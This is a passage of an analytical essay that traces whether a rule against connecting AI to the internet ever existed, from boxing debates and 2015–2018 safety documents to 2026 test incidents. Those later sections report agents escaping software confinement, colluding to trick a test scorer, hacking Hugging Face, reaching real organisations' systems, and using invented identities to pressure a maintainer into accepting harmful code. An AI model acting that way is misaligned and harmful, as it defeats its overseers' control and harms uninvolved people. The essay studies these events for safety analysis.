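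Right after the item about the internet, Tegmark retold a recent joke of Yudkowsky's that implies a different history of the rule. In the joke, people used to tell Yudkowsky that he was silly to worry, because developers with a really strong AI would obviously keep it in a box and never connect it to the internet. Then the developers made a chatbot. Within about a minute, Tegmark had described isolation both as safety researchers' advice and as the reason their critics gave for ignoring them. Both could be true, since one group can recommend what another takes for granted. But if everybody already expected developers to keep AI offline, it is less clear why researchers would have spent many years telling them to.

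The clip's title makes internet access seem more important to the interview than it was. Tegmark spends a few sentences on it and much longer on social media. The episode's page on the Lex Fridman Podcast site lists thirteen chapters for a conversation of more than two and a half hours, and none of them is about internet access.

### How the lists spread

Other people soon repeated Tegmark's lists, usually with more confidence than he had shown. Tegmark had called these things dangerous to do, but *The case for halting AI development*, a listener's notes on the Fridman interview, has a heading that says people are "violating all the reasonable safety norms". The notes list internet access as one violation, with Microsoft's Bing Chat and the program AutoGPT as examples, and add one more, letting AI systems interact with and improve each other.

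Futurism reported that Tegmark argued the industry shouldn't have taught AI to code, connected it to the internet or given it a public API. This is a fair account of what he thought, but it presents the point as his own opinion when he was describing past wisdom, so readers would not learn that there was supposed to have been a rule.

The actor George Takei, by contrast, treated the four items on the list as safeguards that people had already thrown away. In *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*, he quoted the phrase about conventional wisdom and said the list had made his stomach drop. He dated the breach of the internet rule to March 23, 2023, when OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services. He feared both the AI itself and bad actors who might hijack it. The second fear has little to do with boxing, which is meant to protect people from the AI even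 if everyone using it is honest.

These three texts show that the idea of a broken rule became popular in 2023. Because they all depend on Tegmark, they add no independent evidence that such a rule existed before 2020.

### The reassurance that failed

Yudkowsky, who was on the other side of the argument, gives a separate account of it. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* is a web page on If Anyone Builds It, the site accompanying his book with Nate Soares. It says that fifteen years earlier, skeptics objected that nobody would be "dumb enough" to give an AI much freedom. They said developers would surely keep it in a physical and digital box, where only well-trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers could talk to it. Big Think quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people "would always say" they could put a superintelligence in a box with no internet connection, but that in real life everyone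 connects AI immediately.

The skeptics' prediction that no company would ever put an advanced AI online also failed. Anyone who relied on it in 2010 as their reason not to worry needed a different reason by 2023. Yudkowsky uses the failure to argue that people are less careful than his critics assumed, and he has a good case on that point. But the failure doesn't show whether connecting an AI to the internet leads to disaster.

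It is harder to say how many people gave that reason. Yudkowsky names none of the skeptics on his site, and people tend to remember their opponents' worst arguments. The older texts offer some evidence that people did give it. Vinge was answering a real proposal when he criticized Drexler's plan for confining superhuman machines, and Bostrom and Russell both listed boxing among the solutions that occur to most people. This doesn't show that it was the usual objection. The AI researchers who disagreed with Bostrom in 2015 mostly told the New Yorker that such a machine was too far off to think about.

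Yudkowsky and Soares also say they used to reply that burying the computers under a dozen meters of concrete would easily make an AI harmless, but nobody could use it for anything. They then imagined letting it talk to one person, Alice, who is supposed to build its inventions. If those inventions are beyond human ability, Alice must do many things she doesn't understand, and the AI has "been given arms and legs". They stress that Alice need not be gullible, because she could be aware of the danger as she follows every instruction and still be unable to tell a cure from a weapon.

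Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist of the period, spent his effort explaining why boxes would fail, so he was unlikely to campaign for an air gap. He was not against isolation, since he wrote in 2008 that a well-designed AI should not be the only precaution. But it would be a stretch to name him as a source of the rule that, in Tegmark's version of events, the industry later broke.

### Complaints when ChatGPT went online

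People usually complain when others break a norm, and some did in March 2023, after OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use a web browser and outside services. In *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, a section of a blog post about the announcement, the blogger wrote that direct access to the internet and to other programs seemed about the least safe choice. The blogger singled out Zapier, which links a person's accounts so that a program can act in all of them.

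The researcher known as davidad (2023) noticed that OpenAI had applied the rule to one tool but not another. OpenAI let ChatGPT write and run code but cut that tool off from the internet so that the code would not directly affect the world. Through Zapier, however, the same model could carry out more than 50,000 kinds of action in 5,000 apps. The Omegas made a similar distinction with Pandora's Box but were more consistent, since they also refused to let Prometheus buy advertisements.

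Somebody replied to davidad that the model was not an agent and had no goals. Giving it control of real things could be dangerous in the way a self-driving car is, the same person said, but a model of this type would never take over the world. Davidad answered that the model could still imitate characters that do have goals. Neither disputed that OpenAI had connected the model to the internet, but they disagreed about what kind of system it was, a question that short statements of the rule don't address.

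The blogger also made the good point that if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the danger already existed before plugins, which only saved people some effort. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-4 through its API, so any developer could write a program that passed the model's answers to a browser, a bank or an email account and returned the results. Readers quoted and argued over this point in the comments on *GPT-4 Plugs In*, a copy of the same post. One reader objected that OpenAI had specially trained the model to use plugins, which customers could not do themselves, and that this training would make it better with tools in general.

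This exchange did not establish exactly when the rule had been broken. Takei chose the day of the plugin announcement, while the blogger's reasoning points to the day OpenAI opened the API. Another possible date is 2021, when OpenAI let WebGPT send queries to a live search engine. If people had really agreed on a rule, they would presumably have defined what counted as connecting an AI to the internet.

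The same discussion contains a direct contradiction of Tegmark. One commenter gave this history of the boxing debate:

1. Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone.
2. Technological optimists suggested putting the dangerous AI in a box.
3. Yudkowsky explained, correctly in the commenter's view, why a box would fail.
4. Twenty years later, the optimists agreed that boxes don't work and didn't bother with one.
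5. The people worried about safety were shocked.

The commenter thought it strange to complain about a missing precaution when "no one ever said" that it was needed. The year before, they had proposed a precaution in which developers would train an AI on data with no information about people or computers, run it in isolation, and check the art and games it made before selling them. The safety researchers the commenter asked said this might gain a little time but would not work against an extremely superhuman machine. A few months later, the researchers thought it was reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

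This is one anonymous person's memory, written partly as a joke, and "no one" is too strong. Russell asked for an oracle at a workshop in 2018, and Bostrom recommended boxing for the early stages. But the older texts do show, as the commenter suggests, that writers put far more work into proving that isolation would eventually fail than into asking anybody to try it. Another commenter blamed Yudkowsky for this, saying he had treated every imperfect precaution as worthless when one might have slowed things down or given some warning. That is unfair to what he wrote in 2008, though it may fairly describe the effect he had.

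### Six documents, 2015 to 2018

Memories written down in 2023 are a poor guide to what people wanted in 2016. Six documents from the period are better evidence. They are a selection of prominent texts and don't cover the whole field, but together they involve many of the people who would have had to know about the rule.

The closest match comes from Tegmark himself, who wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with Russell and Daniel Dewey to accompany an open letter that thousands of people signed. In a passage on long-term security, the three say it may be useful to create "containers" for AI systems that could behave badly in less controlled surroundings. If containing AI in general proves too hard, they suggest designing each system and its container together, so that the designers can allow for that system's weaknesses.

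In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated isolation as a topic for research. They didn't say that developers should keep AI off the internet, or claim to know how to build a container or whether one would hold. If there had been a settled rule, their paper would have been the obvious place to state it, and one of the three later called the rule conventional wisdom.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, takes a more practical approach. It describes five ways a learning system might cause accidents, mostly using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. Neither the five problems nor the main solutions involve keeping the system offline. The paper does suggest using a sandbox, a sealed-off area inside a computer, to stop a system from tampering with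 the score it learns from, but this would not keep the system from reaching the outside world.

The 23 Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organized in January 2017. None of them is about internet access, though several are about very advanced AI. One is that systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures", and another is that teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. These two are related to the first and last items on Tegmark's 2023 list, although the one on self-improvement calls for controls, not a ban on teaching AI to code.

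In its Charter (2018), which is about a page long, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start helping a careful, well-intentioned project if one got close to AGI first. The Charter contains no commitment about what OpenAI would connect to the internet.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, is about people who might use AI for hacking, fraud, propaganda or drone attacks. The internet comes up constantly as the place where such people would find their victims, but keeping AI offline is not one of the main recommendations. One idea they thought worth exploring directly contradicts Tegmark's third rule. A company could keep its program on its own servers and let customers use it remotely, under terms that forbid abuse and with limits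 on how fast they can use it. This is more or less a public API, which Tegmark listed five years later as something conventional wisdom forbade, because criminals could build it into their own code. Brundage, Avin and colleagues, who specialized in this kind of misuse, had suggested it as a possible safeguard because the alternative they had in mind was giving the whole program away.

The sixth document is the closest to a count of opinions. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The questions covered when AI would outperform people, how fast it would improve after that, how good or bad the results might be and whether society should prioritize safety research more. Grace and colleagues didn't ask whether developers should isolate a powerful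 AI, so the survey can't show how many researchers would have said yes.

Grace and her colleagues asked their respondents about Russell's argument that a very capable machine with badly chosen goals would do exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted. When Russell first published the argument, he said the harm could be irreversible, especially if the machine was connected through the internet to the world's information and infrastructure. About 70 percent of respondents thought the argument pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. This result only hints at their views on internet access, because they were judging the whole argument. Russell's "especially" also means that he thought an unconnected machine could be dangerous.

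The Asilomar Principles make it hard to believe that the rule is missing because it seemed too obvious to mention or because the machines it applied to seemed too remote. They include obvious advice, such as that AI should be safe and should benefit as many people as possible, and one of them deals specifically with superintelligence.

### What people did with their programs

The rule could have existed in laboratories without appearing in any declaration. These five systems are the sort of case where it might have come up:

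| System | Who made it? | What could it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra (1990) | Thomas Ray, an ecologist | Nothing outside a simulated computer |
| NELL (2010) | Carnegie Mellon University | Stored web pages, live searches and, later, a Twitter account |
| Tay (2016) | Microsoft | Anyone on Twitter who wrote to it |
| Universe (2016) | OpenAI | Games, browsers and other software, through a screen, keyboard and mouse |
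| World of Bits (2017) | Researchers at Stanford and OpenAI | Small made-up web pages and recordings of real ones |

Tierra is the best example of deliberate isolation. Ray wanted to watch evolution happen in a computer, so he wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, with occasional errors. The copies competed for memory and processing time, and soon shorter programs appeared that survived by using the copying instructions of longer ones. A program that copies itself and evolves is alarming because it resembles a virus that nobody controls.

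Ray dealt with this by running his creatures on a simulated computer with its own machine language. A real processor can't carry out instructions in that language, so a creature that somehow got onto another machine would have been meaningless data there. This is a rare example of boxing a real program, and the clearest one. The protection came from the language, not from keeping the computer offline, and Ray put the program online a few years later. In the mid-1990s, he proposed a kind of nature reserve for digital organisms, spread over many computers connected by the internet, and he went on to build a network version of Tierra in which the creatures could move between machines. He thought the simulated computer made this safe.

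Ray's creatures also had almost no intelligence. He was worried about copying, the last of the four kinds of access, and designed his precaution to prevent it.

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was closer to what Barrat feared, at least in theory. Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon started it in January 2010 and left it running continuously to teach itself facts from the web. It had a store of about 500 million pages and could look up more through a search engine. Robotica's rule against connecting any self-learning AI would have forbidden it. NELL's best-known mistake was to classify internet cookies as baked goods. Sentences about deleting cookies and deleting files then led it to classify computer files as baked goods too. The team's main safety measure, if it counts as one, was to have people correct such errors before NELL built on them. There seems to be no well-known complaint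 from the time that NELL should have been offline.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016, drew many complaints. It was supposed to chat like a teenager and learn from the people it talked to. Some of them taught it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day and apologized. Critics mostly asked why the company hadn't filtered what Tay could say or foreseen the abuse. This was the reverse of the harm described in the boxing literature, because people on the network corrupted the machine. An air gap would still have prevented it, but would also have defeated Tay's purpose, which was to talk with people online.

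Universe is the most telling of the five, because its makers cared about long-term safety. OpenAI released it in December 2016 to train AI on more than a thousand games and other programs. The AI saw the pixels on the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, and OpenAI hoped this would eventually let it do anything a person can do with a computer. If the field had had a taboo against giving AI this sort of access, people at OpenAI would have known about it.

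Safety researchers are known to have used Universe themselves. Later that month, Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark described an AI they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the AI found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the AI still scored about 20 percent more than human players. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the AI's behavior was a real example of one of the paper's five problems. He and Clark took it as a lesson about choosing goals and did not suggest that the AI should have had less access to software.

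Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues kept their AI off the live web for much of *World of Bits* (2017), mainly to make their experiments consistent rather than to follow the rule against live connections. They wanted to train the AI on tasks such as filling in a form to book a flight. Because real websites change from day to day, they recorded the traffic between a browser and several travel sites and replayed it to the AI. Every attempt then started from the same page, so they could compare results fairly. As a side effect, an AI that learns by clicking at random couldn't send an airline thousands of bookings. The recordings were a stopgap, because the researchers' goal was an AI that could use the real web.

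### A norm, a proposal or a story?

A norm exists when people expect one another to behave in a certain way and object when someone doesn't. By that standard, the evidence for a norm before 2020 is poor. Nobody in this selection described the rule as something developers had agreed to. Mitchell's team, Microsoft and OpenAI put learning systems online without having to defend the decision to connect them. Ray changed his mind about the network but kept the simulated computer.

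Tegmark could fairly reply that the rule was for powerful AI, and that a program that classifies files as baked goods isn't powerful. On this reading, NELL, Tay and Universe never broke the rule, because it didn't apply to them yet. But then nobody could have followed it before 2020 either. People could sincerely agree with the rule, but there was not yet any AI for which they would have had to comply with it.

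"Proposal" describes the serious texts much better. Bostrom, Russell and, more loosely, the 2015 research agenda proposed isolation as something worth doing or studying when the time came. Urban's story is the only pre-2020 text in which AI companies have all accepted the rule, and Robotica breaks it. There's no sign that Tegmark took the idea from Urban. He could easily have formed it from years of unrecorded conversations, in which safety researchers may well have told each other that connecting a powerful AI to the internet would be foolish.

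By March 2023 a few people clearly expected OpenAI to hold back, since they were so angry about plugins. OpenAI seems to have felt some of the same pressure, because it kept its code tool offline and cited safety. Something like a norm may have been forming among people who worried about AI, at about the time OpenAI, the leading company, made it commercially hopeless to follow.

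## How capable a machine did the claim assume, and has one been connected?

If the rule against connecting AI to the internet applied only to powerful AI, as Tegmark could say in its defense, it matters how powerful its authors meant. Few of them gave a definition. But the main non-fiction texts all give or imply a starting level and a level at which going online becomes dangerous, and most also assume a speed of progress:

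| Author | Level at the start | Level at which connection becomes dangerous | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Seems stupider than any person | Can solve problems in biochemistry that no human can | Uneven, with sudden jumps |
| Chalmers, 2010 | About human level | Far above human level | Probably years from better than human to superintelligent |
| Barrat, 2013 | "Cockroach smart", and already online | From about human level upward | Two days from human level to a thousand times that |
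| Bostrom, 2014 and 2015 | Below a mouse | Superintelligent | Many years to reach human level, then very little time |
| Urban, 2015 | A program that imitates handwriting | Superintelligent | Too fast for its makers to notice |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Slightly worse than its makers at programming AI | Superintelligent | Hours to days |
| Musk, 2017 | Already online | About that of a skilled hacker | Not stated |
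| Russell, 2019 | Today's AI, with superintelligence ten years off | Superintelligent | Up to a decade of warning |

Chalmers was discussing how a machine might leave a sealed simulation, which is much the same problem as whether to connect a machine to the internet.

Most of these writers worried about a superintelligence. Musk's AI needs far less ability than that, and Yudkowsky's could in principle be brilliant at biochemistry and mediocre at almost everything else. Bostrom and Barrat instead describe a machine moving up a single scale of intelligence, from animal to genius, so that a machine brilliant at one task would soon be brilliant at all of them.

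### How long people have to react

Whether developers must forbid a connection in advance depends on how much the machine can improve before people notice trouble and disconnect it. If its ability doubles every *T* days and people take *L* days to react, its ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) before they disconnect it.

Suppose people need a week to decide to disconnect a machine. Barrat's machine doubles in just under five hours, so it would double about 35 times in that week and become some 30 billion times more capable. That number is absurd, but it does show that the decision would come much too late. A machine that doubles every four months would improve by about 4 percent in the same week, so measures that worked against it at the start would probably still work at the end.

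If progress is slow, developers don't need to ban internet access. They can let a system read web pages, watch what it does for a few months, then let it fill in forms, and later let it spend small amounts of money. If it misbehaves, they can withdraw the most recent permission and leave the others in place.

Even if progress is slow, developers who withdraw a permission can't always undo what the system did with it. If the system has already copied itself to a stranger's computer, disconnecting the developer's copy achieves very little, so access that allows such copying may need to be banned however slow progress is. Slow progress also gives customers time to build their businesses around a connected system. By the time a developer wants to disconnect it, many people may have a good reason to object, which is the difficulty Bostrom raised about the off switch.

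### Not knowing how strong it is

Developers also have to know how capable their system is. Suppose tests might reveal only a quarter of what a system can do. To be safe, developers would have to keep it offline once it scored a quarter of the level at which connection becomes dangerous. If the tests turned out to be accurate, they would have kept a harmless system offline while its capability doubled twice.

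At one doubling every four months, that means waiting eight months to release a product that competitors may already be selling. At Barrat's speed, it means waiting less than ten hours. Caution about measurement is therefore a very small sacrifice in a fast takeoff but a large one in a slow takeoff. Robotica's broad rule against connecting any self-learning AI looks sensible in Urban's story partly because the company would have lost so little by obeying it slightly longer.

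Tests can easily be too easy to measure the most a system can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two of OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, and one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models are at least this capable and may be more so.

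OpenAI had faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", covers a model that can attack many well-defended real systems without human help. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said only that it could not rule this level out. At that point, a rule for Critical models would have covered Astra only if it included models that might be Critical.

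Testers may have to connect a system to the internet to learn whether connecting it is safe, which breaks the rule they are trying to apply. AISI gave some of its test agents a live connection to learn what they could do with the tools a human attacker would have. Testing doesn't always require access, though. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and still learned a good deal.

### What models could do by the end of 2026

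Language models first got web browsing with WebGPT in 2021, and ChatGPT got plugins in March 2023. The models connected to the internet today are far more capable than either.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every four months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or forty months, which is about 600 times as long as the two days Barrat's machine takes. The comparison is rough, because task length is not the same as intelligence.

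Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a task taking a person half an hour was barely harder for AI than one taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

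METR's tests also mostly used tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. In November 2026 METR added some tasks that need judgment, and the models did much worse. METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's summary, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

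Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that on real work inside OpenAI and Google, AI manages much shorter tasks than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a developer who relied on METR's chart would keep some systems offline unnecessarily. But his argument is about messy office and research work. Breaking into a computer, the ability that matters most for a machine with an internet connection, is closer to METR's original tasks because the attempt clearly succeeds or fails.

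AI models have rapidly improved at simulated network attacks. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one on a small, weakly defended network. The Zero Energy simulation has stronger defenses, and its designers didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper, with a median cost of $168 per successful run, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

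The result has limits. A setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

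### Is an intelligence explosion under way?

The fast scenarios depend on AI that improves AI, and some of that is now happening. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 percent of the increase to the use of AI and said the increase was not due to faster growth in computing power.

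Both figures are very uncertain, and METR thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to take a lot on trust. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

This is a real but mild case of the feedback Good described. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, whereas Prometheus did the research itself. In Chalmers' model, each design cycle takes half as long as the one before, but a single doubling of speed can't show whether another will follow. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. For now, developers still have months to react.

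### Three ways onto the internet

In 2026, AI agents acted on real systems without permission in tests at three organizations. The agents were online for a different reason each time.

In July, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet despite the company's attempt to keep them off it, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were confined by software rather than an air gap, since they could use an internal service that was itself online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents helped each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, although they had no permission to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

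Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of hacking did not improve their scores. The agents gained control of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, but OpenAI says that its own customers' data was unaffected.

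After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had believed the models were offline, and the instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the models reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the report hadn't noticed anything.

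AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

AISI's figures work out at about one run in 12, but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are uncertain because some agents reused accounts and material left by earlier ones, so the runs weren't independent. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is a much lower rate, but most of its test environments really had no internet connection. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a connected model would do such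 things in ordinary use.

The older texts covered two of these situations. Barrat, Bostrom and Tegmark expected a machine to get past its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did, and Robotica's engineers chose to connect their machine, as AISI did. A connection that nobody knows about is less familiar, and the closest example is the chimpanzee in Vinge's 1966 story, whose keepers accidentally wire him to the government's databank. A rule against connecting AI does nothing about this unless somebody also checks for accidental connections.

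### How long people took to notice

AISI's agents began misbehaving on July 25. A security alert went off on July 28, and the institute shut everything down within an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it on July 24. At OpenAI, an agent left the first unauthorized message for the other agents on May 12. Some staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

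With a doubling every four months, leading models improve by about 70 percent in three months. Developers can tolerate such a delay, though not comfortably. At Barrat's speed, a model would have improved more than 30,000-fold even in AISI's three days.

Slow progress gave these organizations time to adjust access step by step, but they used that time badly at first. AISI had decided that internet access was an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. It then did roughly what a gradual approach requires. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and, by October, was ready to resume most of its testing. Its testers now have to justify internet access.

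### A warning or a reassurance?

These cases can be read as showing that the old worry was right but assumed a more capable machine than was needed. The agents attacked Hugging Face over a test score, without being told to. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

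The behavior also fits the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek more access. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and other things that might be useful to the group. The agents had a very hard test to pass, and getting out looked like a way to pass it. They had no grand plan and showed no resentment of their confinement.

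The other reading is that connection brought limited harm from which people could recover. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. In the British case, Scientific American notes, there is no evidence that anyone was hurt, and the agents didn't break out of their sandbox. All three organizations were running hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards off. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. Anthropic's newest model stopped its attack on its own once it concluded that its target was real, which an older model had failed to do.

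The damage so far has been limited partly because the machines were still weak enough for people and ordinary security measures to stop them, so it is a poor guide to the next incident. A person refused the code, and an alert caught the strange traffic. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The attack did not test defenses against the Astra models, which passed every completed run. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had nothing to do with it.

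The worried reading also has a weakness, because these agents were told to break into computers and broke into the wrong ones, which is a long way from a handwriting program that kills everyone. Better instructions and a properly closed connection might have prevented Anthropic's incidents altogether, with no advance in making AI share human values. Still, it seems fair to conclude that a connection can make a badly controlled system dangerous to strangers well before superintelligence. Musk came closest to predicting that among the authors in the table.

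### Which conditions have been met?

The older texts assumed several things about the machine besides its general level. By December 2026, some were true of real systems:

| Condition | Who assumed it? | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A live connection for sending and acting | All of them, at the dangerous stage | Yes |
| Breaking into other computers | Bostrom, Urban, Tegmark | Yes, though nobody has shown that it works against a capable security team |
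| Seeking access in order to achieve something else | Omohundro, Bostrom, Tegmark | Yes, in the Hugging Face attack |
| Getting past its isolation | Barrat, Bostrom, Tegmark | Past software restrictions, but not past an air gap in these cases |
| Persuading people to help | Yudkowsky, Barrat, Urban | An agent tried in AISI's tests, and its main target refused |
| Speeding up AI research | Good, Barrat, Tegmark | Partly, mostly by assisting human researchers |
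| Copying itself to survive a shutdown | Barrat, Urban | Not in Anthropic's cases, and AISI could still stop its agents |
| Going from human level to far beyond it within days | Barrat, Tegmark | No |
| Superintelligence | Most of them | No |

The conditions haven't been met in the order you would expect if capability were a single scale. One model can break into a hardened network in five hours, but AI of the same generation can't design a test that METR's staff would use. One of Anthropic's models published harmful software but couldn't get the money for a phone number, which Prometheus could have earned on its first evening. It isn't useful to ask whether such a system is above or below human level, and a rule that takes effect at human level would be very hard to apply to it.

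As far as is known, nobody has built the kind of machine that Bostrom, Urban and Tegmark worried about, so nobody has connected one to the internet. The systems now online can do some of what the three men expected only from a superintelligence, chiefly hacking, but they are much worse at most of the rest.
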